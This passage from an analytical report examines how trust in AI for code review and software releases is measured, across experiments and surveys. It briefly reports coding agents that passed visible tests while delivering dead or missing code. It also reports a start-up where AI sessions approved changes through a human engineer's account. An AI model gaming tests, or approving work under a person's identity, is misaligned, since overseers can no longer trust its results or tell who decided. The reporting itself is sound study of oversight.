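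Their main objection is that acceptance is a behaviour with many causes, including time pressure, task difficulty and who will bear the consequences of a mistake. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), a study of 66,329 interactions at a large technology company, suggests how varied these causes are. Developers who had accepted more suggestions in the past were more likely to accept the next one. Acceptance was also associated with older versions of the code editor, which probably have little to do with whether the AI is trustworthy.

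Baltes and colleagues add that even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the trust was appropriate. In the survey reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 99.1% of respondents had at least once accepted AI-written code and later found a subtle bug in it.

Suppose the shop's AI recommends 100 changes for release, of which 90 are sound and ten are faulty. The team accepts 88 of the sound changes and nine of the faulty ones, an acceptance rate of 97%. Nine of the ten faulty changes therefore reached customers, even though the acceptance rate looks like well-placed trust in an AI that is usually right. The table compares the team with four others that received the same recommendations.

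| Team | Right ones followed (of 90) | Wrong ones followed (of 10) | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's team | 88 | 9 | 97% | 89 |
| A more careful team | 90 | 7 | 97% | 93 |
| A team that follows everything | 90 | 10 | 100% | 90 |
| A team that rejects ten at random | 81 | 9 | 90% | 82 |
| A team that never errs | 90 | 0 | 90% | 100 |

The shop's team made one fewer correct decision than it would have made by approving every change. Its three refusals stopped one faulty change and delayed two good ones. The refusals may still have been worthwhile, since charging customers the wrong price is usually worse than releasing two improvements a day late. An acceptance rate doesn't show how many faulty changes were stopped or how many good ones were delayed.

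Comparing the acceptance rate with the AI's accuracy is useful only when acceptance is higher. The two teams at the bottom of the table both accept 90% of the recommendations of an AI that is right 90% of the time, but one catches every fault and the other catches only one. If a team follows 97 recommendations when only 90 are right, however, it must let at least seven faulty changes through.

Two separate rates describe the shop's team much better. It followed 98% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Calculating these rates requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and a company may learn this only when a released change causes trouble. It may never learn whether a change it held back was sound. Ten errors are also too few for a precise estimate. A team that follows nine of ten wrong recommendations could have a long-run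 rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. An AI that was right 99% of the time would have to make about 1,000 recommendations to produce even ten errors.

The acceptance rate can't measure trust when decisions are delegated to the AI. If its approvals take effect automatically, the rate is 100% whatever anyone thinks of the AI. If AI-approved changes merge unless a reviewer objects in time, as some do at Meta, a lack of objections may mean that reviewers agreed or that nobody looked.

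### Experiments that measure trust against correctness

In an experiment, researchers can know in advance which advice is right. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people with programming experience reviewed nine real code changes, each with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject it. Every participant used three versions of the AI reviewer. One gave only its recommendation, one added written feedback, and one also highlighted the relevant lines and explained its reasoning. After using each version, participants rated their trust in it on a seven-question scale.

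| What the AI reviewer showed | Average trust (of 5) | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| With feedback | 3.77 | 89% |
| With feedback and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77% |

Participants reported the most trust in the version with detailed explanations, but they followed the version with plain feedback more often. Gao and colleagues suggest that a detailed explanation gives reviewers more to disagree with. The differences between these two versions were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and an error in the task-assignment software made some combinations more common than others. The result is therefore weak evidence about which kind of explanation works best, but it does give a reason to measure trust and reliance separately.

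The study also included only correct recommendations, meaning ones that matched what the project had actually decided. The experiment could therefore detect when people rejected good advice but not when they accepted bad advice, which is usually the more dangerous error when an AI approves releases.

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to review code and accept or reject a proposed revision, which was correct for some participants and incorrect for others. They also varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect.

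This is hard to reconcile with the survey by Rahman and colleagues, in which most reviewers reported trusting AI-written changes less. The discrepancy may be partly because the survey asked people to compare AI with humans, which prompts them to think of a difference, whereas each participant in the experiment saw only one label. The tasks also differed, and a small revision gives a reviewer less to worry about than a whole pull request. The experiment may also have missed a small effect, since Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often if the label named a machine. Still, a team that says it is wary of AI-written code may not treat it differently when reviewing it.

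Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues (2023), in which 47 participants did programming tasks related to security. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more confident that their code was secure.

Experiments also have limitations. The participants in Gao and colleagues' study did not own the code and faced no consequences for a wrong decision. Researchers who want enough errors to analyse may also have to include far more bad advice than a good tool would give, which could make participants suspicious. It also gives participants much less practice at approving than a reviewer gets when the AI has been right 200 times in a row.

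A company could get closer to real conditions by planting known faults among its own changes and counting how many its reviewers approve on the AI's recommendation. A separate block would keep the faults out of production. The company would need months to collect enough cases, and reviewers who heard about the test would probably read more carefully for a while.

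## How many people say they trust AI to decide releases

The widely quoted figures on AI and releases come from surveys, which measure how many people say they trust AI. That share ranges from 3% to about 90%, depending on the survey and on which answers count as trust. A test with planted faults would instead show how far a team relies on its AI.

### Two sets of figures from one company

Tricentis asked about AI and release decisions in both of its yearly surveys. In 2025 it announced that nine in ten technology chiefs and software delivery teams were confident in AI's ability to make these decisions autonomously. In June 2026 it announced that 83% of organisations trusted AI agents to make them. On the same day, Welsh (2026) wrote in *New report*, on the company's blog, that confidence in AI agents making release decisions had dropped from 48% to 34% in a year. ERP Today's *AI Made Code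 Faster* printed the 83% and the 34% close together without explaining how both could be true.

The 83% and 34% figures can both be true if they count different answers. Surveys usually measure trust on a scale, with options such as "fully", "somewhat" and "not at all". The 83% probably adds up all the positive answers, while the 34% counts only the strongest. Tricentis' full report supports this reading, because it describes the drop from 48% to 34% as a drop in "high confidence". The report also says that 82% of organisations felt "at least somewhat prepared" to govern AI agents and 35% felt fully prepared, but the company's press release said that 82% were prepared. The company may have dropped a "somewhat" from the 83% figure in the same way. The report doesn't print the questions or the answer options, so this remains an inference.

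If it is right, subtraction gives the size of the group in the middle:

| Trust in AI to make release decisions | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 48% | 34% |
| Qualified trust | about 42% | 49% |
| No trust, or undecided | about 10% | 17% |

The 2025 column is approximate because "nine in ten" is rounded. If the exact share was between 86% and 94%, the middle group was between 38% and 46% and grew by at least three points. High confidence fell by 14 points, and the other two groups each gained about seven.

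In 2026, about 59% of the people counted as trusting AI held a qualified view, compared with about 47% a year earlier. Qualified views could vary widely. One person might let an AI release corrections to product descriptions but nothing that affects prices, while another might accept its decisions as long as a colleague could overrule them. For a company considering delegation, the 34% is probably the more useful figure, although even people with high confidence might want to keep the human approval.

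### Able to decide, or trusted to decide

Tricentis also described the two headline figures differently, as confidence in AI's "ability to autonomously make software release decisions" in 2025 and as trust in agentic AI "to make release decisions" in 2026.

The first wording is about what AI can do, and the second is closer to what people would let it do. A release manager at a bank could say yes to the first and no to the second. They may believe that an AI could judge changes as well as the staff do, but not trust it with the decision because nobody has agreed who would answer for a mistake. The 2025 wording is also stricter because it says "autonomously". Somebody who agreed in 2026 that AI agents could make release decisions may have pictured a person confirming each one.

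These differences could push the result in either direction, so the seven-point fall in the headline is hard to interpret. They may matter less for the 14-point fall in high confidence, which is larger and which Tricentis presents as a like-for-like comparison. But if the wording of that question changed too, the new wording could account for part of the fall.

Neither question covers whether an AI makes release decisions at the respondent's own company, so both figures could be accurate even if hardly any organisation lets an AI make them.

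### Chief executives and testers

Tricentis found that 81% of chief executives had high trust in AI to decide releases, compared with 56% of staff in quality assurance (QA), who test software, and DevOps, who build and run the systems that release it. Welsh gives 50% for QA directors, which is compatible with the 56% because QA directors are presumably part of that larger group.

The question behind these figures was much broader than release decisions. According to the report, it concerned "the AI-driven systems, data, and automation tools that inform" decisions about software delivery. That could include a dashboard, a test tool or a risk score, and in each case a person might still make the decision. Tricentis has not broken down the 83% or the 34% by role, so the surveys don't show how many testers trust an AI to release software.

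The answers suggest that people trust AI more as an adviser than as a decision-maker. Even among QA directors, 50% had high trust in the tools that inform decisions, while 34% of all respondents had high confidence in agents that make them. The comparison is loose because "high" may cover different answers in the two questions, and some of the tools may be ordinary test automation that people have used for years.

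In the same survey, 44% of executives also considered their company very prepared to put AI agents to work and govern them at scale, compared with 23% of QA and DevOps staff. Welsh argues that this is because executives see faster delivery while practitioners do the daily work of checking what the AI does. That is plausible, and it would mean that the less trusting group has better evidence. But testers also have a reason to be sceptical of a tool that might take over part of their job, and the survey can't separate these two explanations.

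### What developers told Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a yearly survey that shows much less trust in AI. The 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June and received 49,009 responses from 166 countries, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

Stack Overflow (2025) asked how much people trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their development work. 3% trusted it highly, 30% trusted it somewhat, and 46% distrusted it. The remaining fifth or so presumably chose a neutral answer. Among developers with more than ten years' experience, 2.5% highly trusted it and 21% highly distrusted it. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025), 43% trusted AI highly or somewhat in 2024, so that share fell by ten points in a year when more developers started using the tools.

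The survey also asked which tasks people used AI for, or planned to use it for in the next three to five years. Deployment and monitoring met the most resistance of the 13 tasks listed, and Stack Overflow reported that 76% did not plan to use AI for it. This figure is somewhat too high as a share of developers. The published counts imply that it covers only the 25,349 people who ruled out AI for at least one task, and leaves out everyone who ruled out none. Adding up the answers for each task gives a fairer comparison:

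| Task | Use AI now | Plan to | Don't plan to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Testing code | 26% | 37% | 37% |
| Committing and reviewing code | 20% | 31% | 50% |
| Deployment and monitoring | 10% | 25% | 65% |

Developers were most open to AI writing code, less open to it testing or reviewing code, and least open to its involvement in releasing changes to users.

Even the corrected 65% doesn't directly contradict Tricentis' nine in ten. A developer may have no plans to use AI for deployment because ordinary automation does the job well, as it did at Instagram, or because another team is responsible for it. The item also combines deployment with monitoring, so it isn't only about releases.

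Another result from 2025 is evidence against widespread confidence in autonomous decisions. In a Stack Overflow question specifically about AI agents, 87% of respondents agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of the information agents provide. People tend to agree with statements about being concerned, so the figure probably overstates the worry. Still, most of these developers were very likely not ready to let an agent decide a release unsupervised.

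### The new questions of 2026

Stack Overflow's 2026 survey drew 30,903 responses, and several of its questions about AI were new or reworded. According to Our World in Data, the question about use now refers to "AI tools or AI agents in your role at work" instead of AI tools in the development process.

The trust question changed more. People no longer placed themselves on a scale from high trust to high distrust, and instead chose the circumstances in which they trusted AI's output. Stack Overflow (2026) published the answers of 14,304 people:

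| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow added up the four answers that express some trust and announced that 87% now had "some level of trust" in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". Trust may have risen, but we can't tell by how much because the two questions were different. Someone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks counts toward the 87%, but could reasonably have chosen "somewhat distrust" a year earlier. The 31% also differs slightly from the 33% on Stack Overflow's own page for 2025.

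The 6.6% is the most relevant figure for release decisions, since releasing software to customers is normally an important work decision. However, the question covers all work and lets people choose only one answer, so the figure doesn't measure trust in AI to decide releases. Some of the 48% might accept an AI's verdict on a release if they could check it easily, but that is often difficult. A developer can verify a sorting routine in a minute, but may learn whether a release was safe only after customers have used it.

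Use of AI close to production is still limited. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% use AI to generate code in familiar areas and 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. The 2025 figure for production systems was 10%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 2026 item added troubleshooting, which involves finding out why something broke rather than deciding what to release.

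### Trust in the DORA surveys

Google's yearly DORA study of software delivery measures trust in AI-generated output. According to TechTarget (2025), 70% of respondents in 2025 trusted it "somewhat", "a lot" or "a great deal", and 30% trusted it "a little" or "not at all".

TechTarget presents this as a sign of a growing problem with trust, because it puts the share who trust AI at 70%, down from 87.9% in 2024. But it also reports that the share with little or no trust fell from 39.2% to 30%. The two figures for 2024 add up to 127%, so some people must have been counted in both. The most likely explanation is that the 87.9% includes everyone who answered "a little". In that case, about 61% trusted AI at least somewhat in 2024, and trust rose by about nine points in 2025.

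Over the same year, trust in AI fell by ten points in the Stack Overflow survey. The two surveys reached different people and used different answer options. DORA's scale runs from no trust to a great deal of trust, so a doubtful developer can choose "a little" or "somewhat". Stack Overflow's 2025 scale had two degrees of distrust, so the same developer could choose one to express a bad experience.

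DORA also asked how much respondents relied on AI. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) says that 65% were "heavily relying" on it for software development. That figure combines the 37% of respondents who reported moderate reliance with the 28% who relied on it a lot or a great deal.

These are the latest DORA figures and may be the last. *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026) discusses Google's decision to stop running the annual survey. The questions from 2024 and 2025 are still public, so another organisation could repeat them word for word. None of the DORA figures is about release decisions, and someone who trusts AI to write code may still want a person to decide when to release it.

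### How one developer can give several answers

A developer at the online shop might let an AI release changes to product descriptions but read every change to the discount code. Asked in 2026 whether they trust AI agents to make release decisions, they might answer "somewhat", and Tricentis would count them in its 83% but not in its 34%. On Stack Overflow's 2025 question about accuracy, they might remember last month's pricing mistake and choose "somewhat distrust". A year later they could pick "low-risk work tasks only", which would put them in the 87% with some level of trust. In DORA's survey they might choose "a little", which would put them in the 30% with little or no trust.

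The developer's opinion is the same throughout, but the results differ because each question is about a different task and each organisation sets a different cutoff for trust on its scale.

The results also depend on who answers the question. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily AI users in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. A survey of only daily users would therefore have put trust about 16 points above the published 33%. Regular use may build trust, or people who already trust AI may use it more. Tricentis' respondents included senior managers, while Stack Overflow mostly reaches programmers who choose to take part.

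The year of a survey matters because people's experience of AI agents has changed quickly. In mid-2025, only 31% of Stack Overflow's respondents used agents at work, even occasionally. Jennifer Riggins, the technology journalist whom Coelho interviewed, recalls that 61% of developers in that year's DORA survey had never interacted with one. Many people who gave an opinion on autonomous AI in 2025 were imagining a system they had not used. The same answer from somebody who has watched an agent work for six months is stronger evidence, though it may still be weak evidence about releases if the agent only writes code.

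Experience alone doesn't predict whether trust will rise or fall, because it could lower trust among people who expected too much and raise it among people who expected too little.

### Why high confidence fell

Tricentis attributes the fall from 48% to 34% to inadequate oversight of AI. Welsh writes that companies have moved AI agents from trials into real use and discovered that they lack the means to supervise them, such as records of what an agent did and points where a person can step in. Welsh says "the technology performs". On this account, people still believe in AI's capabilities but have lost confidence in their ability to control it.

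The company's report instead attributes the same fall to organisations becoming more careful in how they "scrutinize AI agent accuracy and trustworthiness" now that agents have moved into real workflows. That suggests doubts about the agents themselves. Both explanations could be partly right. Better records and approval steps should restore confidence if the problem is oversight, but if the agents make too many mistakes, a company also needs better agents or should give them less authority.

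Welsh offers two pieces of evidence for the first explanation. One is that 82% of organisations feel at least somewhat prepared to govern AI agents, but only 35% feel fully prepared. This shows that many companies consider their oversight incomplete in 2026. Tricentis gives no matching figures for 2025, so the gap may have been just as wide when trust in AI was higher. The company also doesn't say whether the less prepared organisations trusted AI less, which would be the simplest check of the explanation.

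The other evidence is a list of barriers to AI readiness, in which 27% of respondents named security concerns and 22% named regulatory and compliance requirements. Welsh calls these governance problems, but security concerns could equally be about the technology. For instance, a company might worry that an attacker could trick an agent into approving harmful code. Tricentis also lists skills gaps and data quality issues, each named by 24%, and poor data can make an AI's judgement worse however well a company supervises it. Respondents were naming obstacles to adopting AI, and Tricentis does not report asking anyone why they trusted it less.

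The published results include no test of whether "the technology performs". The nearest evidence is that 37% said AI had brought better quality and risk detection, and 36% said it had brought better accuracy and consistency. These are opinions about the benefits of AI in software delivery generally. To support the claim, Tricentis would need to know how often AI agents had judged releases correctly, and whether that rate had held steady while trust fell.

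A change in who answered could explain some of the fall, since the second survey covered fewer countries and described its respondents differently. A different mix of roles is unlikely to explain all of it. Executives and practitioners differed by 25 points in their trust in AI-driven systems in general. If they differed by the same amount on release decisions, the executives' share of the sample would have had to shrink by 56 percentage points to lower the overall figure by 14 points. Differences between countries might also have contributed, but Tricentis has not published the trust figures by country.

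Experience with agents therefore remains a reasonable explanation for at least part of the drop, and both of Tricentis's explanations start from it. To find out what people learned from that experience, Tricentis could ask the same respondents the 2025 question again and ask those whose answers had changed why. It could also ask whether an agent at their company had ever approved a release that went wrong.

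## What organisations let AI release without human approval

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed companies in June, July and August 2026. It asked whether an AI product had passed the company's evaluations and then failed a customer, and whether the company let AI agents change live systems without a person's approval. The second question comes closer to measuring delegation than questions about trust do, because it is about practice and plans. *The agent evaluation gap* (VentureBeat, 2026) reports the June results, and *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the August results.

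### Practice and plans in August

In August, 27% of the 140 respondents said their organisation already let some low-risk agents deploy changes without human validation. Another 20% were building systems to allow this within 12 months, and 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from the percentages Plumb reports.

| Answer | People | Share of all 140 | Share of the 118 with autonomous agents |
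|---|---|---|---|
| Already allow it for some low-risk agents or changes | 38 | 27% | 32% |
| Building towards it | 28 | 20% | 24% |
| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | 49 | 35% | 42% |
| Unsure | 3 | 2% | 3% |
| No autonomous agents | 22 | 16% | – |

The first two rows add up to 66 people, which is 47% of all respondents and 56% of those whose organisations have autonomous agents. VentureBeat put the 56% in its headline, as the share of enterprises "trusting AI agents to make production changes on their own". But 28 of those 66 worked for organisations that planned to allow this and did not yet do so, and engineering plans are often late or abandoned.

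The best figure for current practice is that 27% of all organisations surveyed, or 32% of those with agents, let AI release software without human approval. Both percentages are far below the 83% of organisations that Tricentis reported trusted AI agents to make release decisions in April. The two companies surveyed different people, but a gap that large is what one would expect if many people who say they trust an AI still want somebody to approve its decisions.

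### What a "yes" covers

In June, VentureBeat asked whether organisations would let an agent put changes to code or systems into production "on automated evaluation results alone", without a person checking them. An automated evaluation uses tests or AI graders to score something without human judgement. The question doesn't specify whether the evaluation scores the change or the agent. At the online shop, scoring the change would mean testing each new version of the discount code before an agent releases it. Scoring the agent could mean giving it a hundred practice tasks in the spring and then letting it release whatever it writes. Scoring the agent gives much less evidence about any particular change, but a shop that did either could answer yes.

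Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "low-risk" meant. VentureBeat's article on the June results, *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026), gives drafting internal summaries and categorising documents as examples of low-risk work. It lists code deployment, financial transactions and data deletion among the actions that need stricter controls. Companies that already let agents deploy code must be using a different definition, perhaps one based on which part of the system a change affects.

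The term "autonomous agent" is used just as loosely. In a separate June survey of 101 people, described in VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, 71% said that a quarter or fewer of their company's "agents" could complete multi-step work on their own, and 10% said that most could. Some of the unapproved releases may therefore come from fairly simple automation that a supplier has labelled an agent.

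Existing release systems make the question harder still. Ten years ago, Instagram released software without a person's approval, but a colleague had normally read the code first. Someone at such a company could answer yes because nobody approves the release, or no because somebody reviews the code. Either answer would also be defensible if changes go ahead unless a reviewer objects in time.

Finally, a yes answer doesn't show how much an organisation delegates. A company that lets one agent update a single library counts the same as one that lets agents release thousands of changes a week.

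### Comparing June, July and August

VentureBeat's headline totals were 66% in June, 75% in July and 56% in August. The rise in July probably comes from a change in which organisations were counted. The June total seems to cover every organisation surveyed, while the July and August totals cover only those with autonomous agents.

The June percentages appear to cover all 157 respondents, including those from organisations without agents, though VentureBeat doesn't say so outright. Its article refers to "66% of respondents", and the report splits the result by company size into groups of 57 and 100, which add up to the full sample. The other June answers also suggest this, because 22% ruled out AI releases without human approval, leaving about 12% unaccounted for. If VentureBeat had excluded organisations without agents, that entire 12% would have had to be unsure or give no clear answer,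 compared with 2% in August.

June and August can therefore be compared on the basis of all respondents:

| Share of all respondents | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow it | 34% | 27% |
| Building towards it | 33% | 20% |
| Rule it out | 22% | 35% |
| No autonomous agents, or unsure | about 12% | 18% |

The combined share that allowed such releases or planned to allow them fell from 66% to 47%. The share planning to allow them fell by about 13 points, and the share already allowing them fell by seven. With samples this small, the seven-point drop could easily be chance, but the changes in plans and refusals are harder to attribute to chance. So there is fair evidence that fewer of the people surveyed expected to remove human approval, but little evidence that organisations had withdrawn existing permissions.

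If nearly all of the 12% unaccounted for in June had no autonomous agents, then about 75% of the organisations with agents allowed such releases or were working towards them. This matches July's figure, so there may have been no rise between June and July.

The fall from July to August needs a different explanation, because those two figures have the same base. Among organisations with agents, the share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%, which Plumb describes as statistically significant. Plumb also considers whether a different mix of respondents caused the fall, but the change in mix should have raised the total by about two points. People with the final say on buying AI, who were more willing than others to do without human approval, made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of the August sample. Within this group, the total fell from 88% to 61%.

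VentureBeat questioned separate groups of volunteers each month rather than following the same organisations, so the surveys can't support Plumb's conclusion that they show a meaningful shift "within the surveyed organizations". Another result suggests that the groups differed in more than their job titles. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Companies seldom adopt software that quickly, and it seems more likely that the August survey reached more of OpenAI's customers or that the question had changed. The same difference in samples could explain some of the apparent caution about releases.

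Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on 12 September, too late to have influenced the August answers. VentureBeat did not establish what else might have made companies more cautious.

### Delegating without full trust

In what VentureBeat calls a paradox, only 5% of respondents in June said they fully trusted automated evaluation, although 34% worked for organisations that already let agents release changes based on it. At least 29% of respondents therefore had reservations about the evaluations but worked for organisations that let agents make some releases.

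The 5% comes from an unusual question. VentureBeat did not ask people how much they trusted evaluations. It asked which limitation most reduced their trust, and "fully trust" was in effect the answer for people with no complaint. Almost anyone can name a weakness in a tool they use, including one they consider very good. The most common complaints were these:

- Evaluations align poorly with real-world outcomes (29%).
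- They are biased or inconsistent (21%).
- They don't explain their verdicts (18%).
- They might leak data or harm privacy (17%).

Somebody who gave the last answer may have had no doubts about the verdicts themselves.

It can also make sense to delegate a decision to an AI without fully trusting it. Suppose the shop's AI wrongly approves one in 50 changes to product descriptions, and each mistake takes five minutes to correct. Paying somebody to read all 50 would probably cost more than the mistake. The same error rate would be unacceptable for the code that charges customers' cards. What VentureBeat calls a paradox would be worrying mainly if companies delegated decisions where mistakes were expensive or hard to reverse. The published results don't show which decisions companies delegated.

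A survey by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services suggests that companies distinguish between important and minor work. Only 6% of companies fully trusted AI agents to run their core business processes autonomously (Lichtenberg, 2025). The survey reached 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025, and AWS and the automation company Workato sponsored it. It took place a year earlier and covered all kinds of business processes, so it is only loosely comparable. Still, a company could easily belong both to the 94% without full trust in agents for core processes and to the 34% that let agents release low-risk changes.

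By July, the share of respondents who fully trusted automated evaluation had risen to 13%, while the share whose main complaint was poor alignment with real-world outcomes had fallen from 29% to 19%. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a briefing from a customer-experience consultancy, treats this as growing confidence. The number of respondents with full trust rose from about eight of 157 to 14 of 108. The drop in complaints about alignment is weak evidence that evaluations had improved, because some respondents may have picked a different main complaint.

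VentureBeat also asked which investment in reliability or evaluation would grow most over the next year. In August, 30% chose human review, 26% chose tools for observing live systems and 21% chose automated evaluation. The answers in June had been similar, and VentureBeat called it a contradiction to remove people from release decisions while spending more on reviewers. But a company can release simple changes automatically and have its reviewers check the difficult ones, and it may need to do both as AI produces more code.

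### Failures after a passed evaluation

In June, half of respondents said that in the previous 12 months their organisation had deployed an AI agent or feature that passed internal evaluations and then caused a failure affecting customers. A quarter said this had happened more than once. Renascence puts the July figures at 49% and 24%, and Plumb gives 61% for August.

The August figure again has a narrower base, because it leaves out organisations that don't evaluate their AI before deployment. The June figure includes them, although VentureBeat's text describes it as half of those that run evaluations. In June, 50% reported a failure, 36% reported none, 8% ran no such evaluations and 6% didn't track causes well enough to know. Without the 8%, the June figure would be 54%, so the increase by August was about seven points, which is small enough to be chance.

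These percentages count organisations that had at least one failure, so they don't show how often a passed evaluation is wrong. If 1% of the AI features that pass go on to fail a customer, an organisation that releases 70 in a year has about an even chance of at least one failure. The June result could reflect fairly accurate evaluations at companies that release many features, or poor evaluations at companies that release few.

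The failures also concern AI products, such as a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong refund policy. An AI agent that releases a faulty change to the discount code is a different case, although the same sort of evaluation may have approved both. The survey doesn't compare automated approval with human approval either. Half the organisations surveyed in June had had a failure, but only 34% let agents release changes based on evaluations alone. So at least 16% had had a failure but did not allow such releases, and a person had presumably approved at least some of the products that failed.

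An agent can pass a test and later fail partly because it may handle the same task differently each time. VentureBeat's article cites guidance from Anthropic that distinguishes succeeding at least once in several attempts from succeeding every time. If an agent completes a task correctly on 90% of attempts, it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 73% chance of succeeding all three times. A company that lets the agent retry until it passes would learn very little about how reliably it will work for customers.

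Live monitoring could catch some of what an evaluation misses, but in June only 23% of organisations automatically checked whether their agents' answers were right. Another 51% monitored only whether the agent was working, for example by measuring response times, errors and costs. An agent that gives a wrong price can look normal on those measures. Companies that don't check answers may also miss failures, so the share that have had at least one failure could be higher than reported.

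### Whether failures lead to more delegation

Based on its July results, VentureBeat claims that organisations that had suffered such a failure trusted automated evaluation less than others did, but were more likely to be removing people from release decisions. According to Renascence's headline, 85% of these organisations were doing so. A summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* goes further and says that failures speed up the adoption of autonomy.

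Renascence gives no matching figure for organisations without a failure, but its other figures allow an estimate. About 53 of the 108 respondents reported a failure, and 85% of 53 is 45. If the 85% has the same base as July's overall 75%, then between 60% and 65% of the other organisations with agents allowed unapproved releases or were building towards them. The difference would be more than 20 points, which is substantial even in a small survey.

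Failures don't necessarily make companies delegate more. VentureBeat asked about failures over the past year and about current practice and plans, so the answers don't show whether the failures or the delegation came first. Some companies may have removed human approval first and had a failure because of it. Heavy use of AI could also lead to both failures and delegation without either causing the other. A company that releases 200 AI features a year is more likely to have at least one failure than a company that releases five, and it has more to gain from automating approval.

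The June results by company size fit the first of these explanations. Among organisations with at least 2,500 employees, 70% allowed releases without human approval or were building towards them, and 54% reported a failure. The figures for smaller organisations were 64% and 48%. Larger companies probably run more AI projects, which would raise both numbers. But only 57 respondents came from larger companies, so each six-point gap amounts to three or four people. There is therefore little evidence for VentureBeat's warning that big companies are moving fastest.

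To test whether failures change behaviour, VentureBeat would need to question the same companies before and after a failure. It could also compare companies that release similar numbers of AI features.

### What can still stop a release

Published accounts from individual companies are more useful than surveys for learning what replaces human approval. At Meta, for example, any of RADAR's three layers can send a change to a person, and the company's deployment tool can still halt the release if error rates rise.

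The 2026 rewrite of Bun relied much more heavily on tests. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *What top engineers read about AI in July 2026* (2026), a post by the software company VirtusLab, reports that one engineer translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, using up to 64 agents at a time. The work cost $165,000 in AI model fees. By 19 July, Anthropic was shipping the new version inside Claude Code, its coding agent.

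Two kinds of check could block the code. Bun's existing tests, written in a third language, could run against the new version to see whether it behaved like the old one. Other AI agents reviewed the translated code for faults. When something went wrong, the rule was to "fix the agent workflow, not the individual output", which means changing the instructions or checks that had let the mistake through so that the agents would not repeat it.

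VirtusLab doesn't say whether a person approved the release. If someone did, they can't have read all the code first. At 500 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, that would have taken one person about 134 eight-hour days. Approval by someone who has mainly seen test results is, in practice, close to releasing whatever passes the tests.

Translating a program also suits this method unusually well. The old program shows the right behaviour, and its tests existed before the agents began, so the agents could not build their own misunderstandings into them. The shop would be in a similar position if it translated its discount code into another programming language and kept the old tests. But if it invented a new kind of discount, it would have no old version to compare with, and somebody would have to decide the right prices.

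Existing tests can still mislead if an agent works only to satisfy them. VirtusLab describes an experiment from *Building to the Test* in which two coding agents had to recreate a user interface component library. When the agents could see the 222 tests, their scores were almost perfect, but the library they delivered was "dead or absent". VirtusLab advises keeping some checks hidden from the agent. It also says that Bun's agents couldn't cheat the test suite, but offers no evidence.

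Other companies keep a person involved in the decision. AWS's DevOps Agent can recommend blocking a release, but a person has to approve any release. In July 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default setting so that the agent waits for permission before each action, though users can still let it work unattended. Even with the default setting, a developer can allow every action without examining the finished change, so these permissions don't amount to approval of a release.

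The software engineer Addy Osmani, whose essays VirtusLab summarises, argues that a person should always decide whether to ship, block or modify a change. Osmani also proposes that companies limit agents' autonomy to work they can easily verify. On that view, a small change doesn't necessarily qualify for automatic release. An online shop could let an agent release a large reorganisation of its product pages if a program could confirm that every page still showed the same text and price. A one-line change to how discounts combine would have to wait for somebody who knows the pricing rules, unless that person had already written tests with the correct prices.

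## How closely people check AI-written code before approving it

Osmani's rule that a person should always decide whether to ship a change helps only if that person understands it. When a developer at the online shop approves new code for handling discounts, the approval record looks the same whether they worked out the price with two discount codes combined or only glanced at the title. A developer who only glanced could still have stopped the release, but was relying on the judgement of whoever wrote the code and the tests.

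### What an approval records

For each approval, GitHub records only the account, the version of the code, the verdict and the time. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined the approvals behind such records at Bashi AI, a three-engineer London start-up that makes credit-analysis software. Manji, the technical lead, ran many AI coding sessions at once, and they used Manji's own GitHub account.

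From 3 October 2026, every change to the company's main code needed passing tests and an approval from an account other than the author's. All 263 changes merged over the next two weeks, excluding routine bot updates, met the rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an AI session had submitted through the lead's account. An AI agent had also done some or all of the work on at least 57 of those 71 changes, though the record listed one person as the author and another as the approver.

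In some of these cases the AI was passing on Manji's decision, and in others Manji had left the decision to the AI, but nobody recorded which. The 27% is therefore the share of changes for which nobody can tell who decided, and the share that no person considered may be much lower. The figure also comes from one small company that relied unusually heavily on agents.

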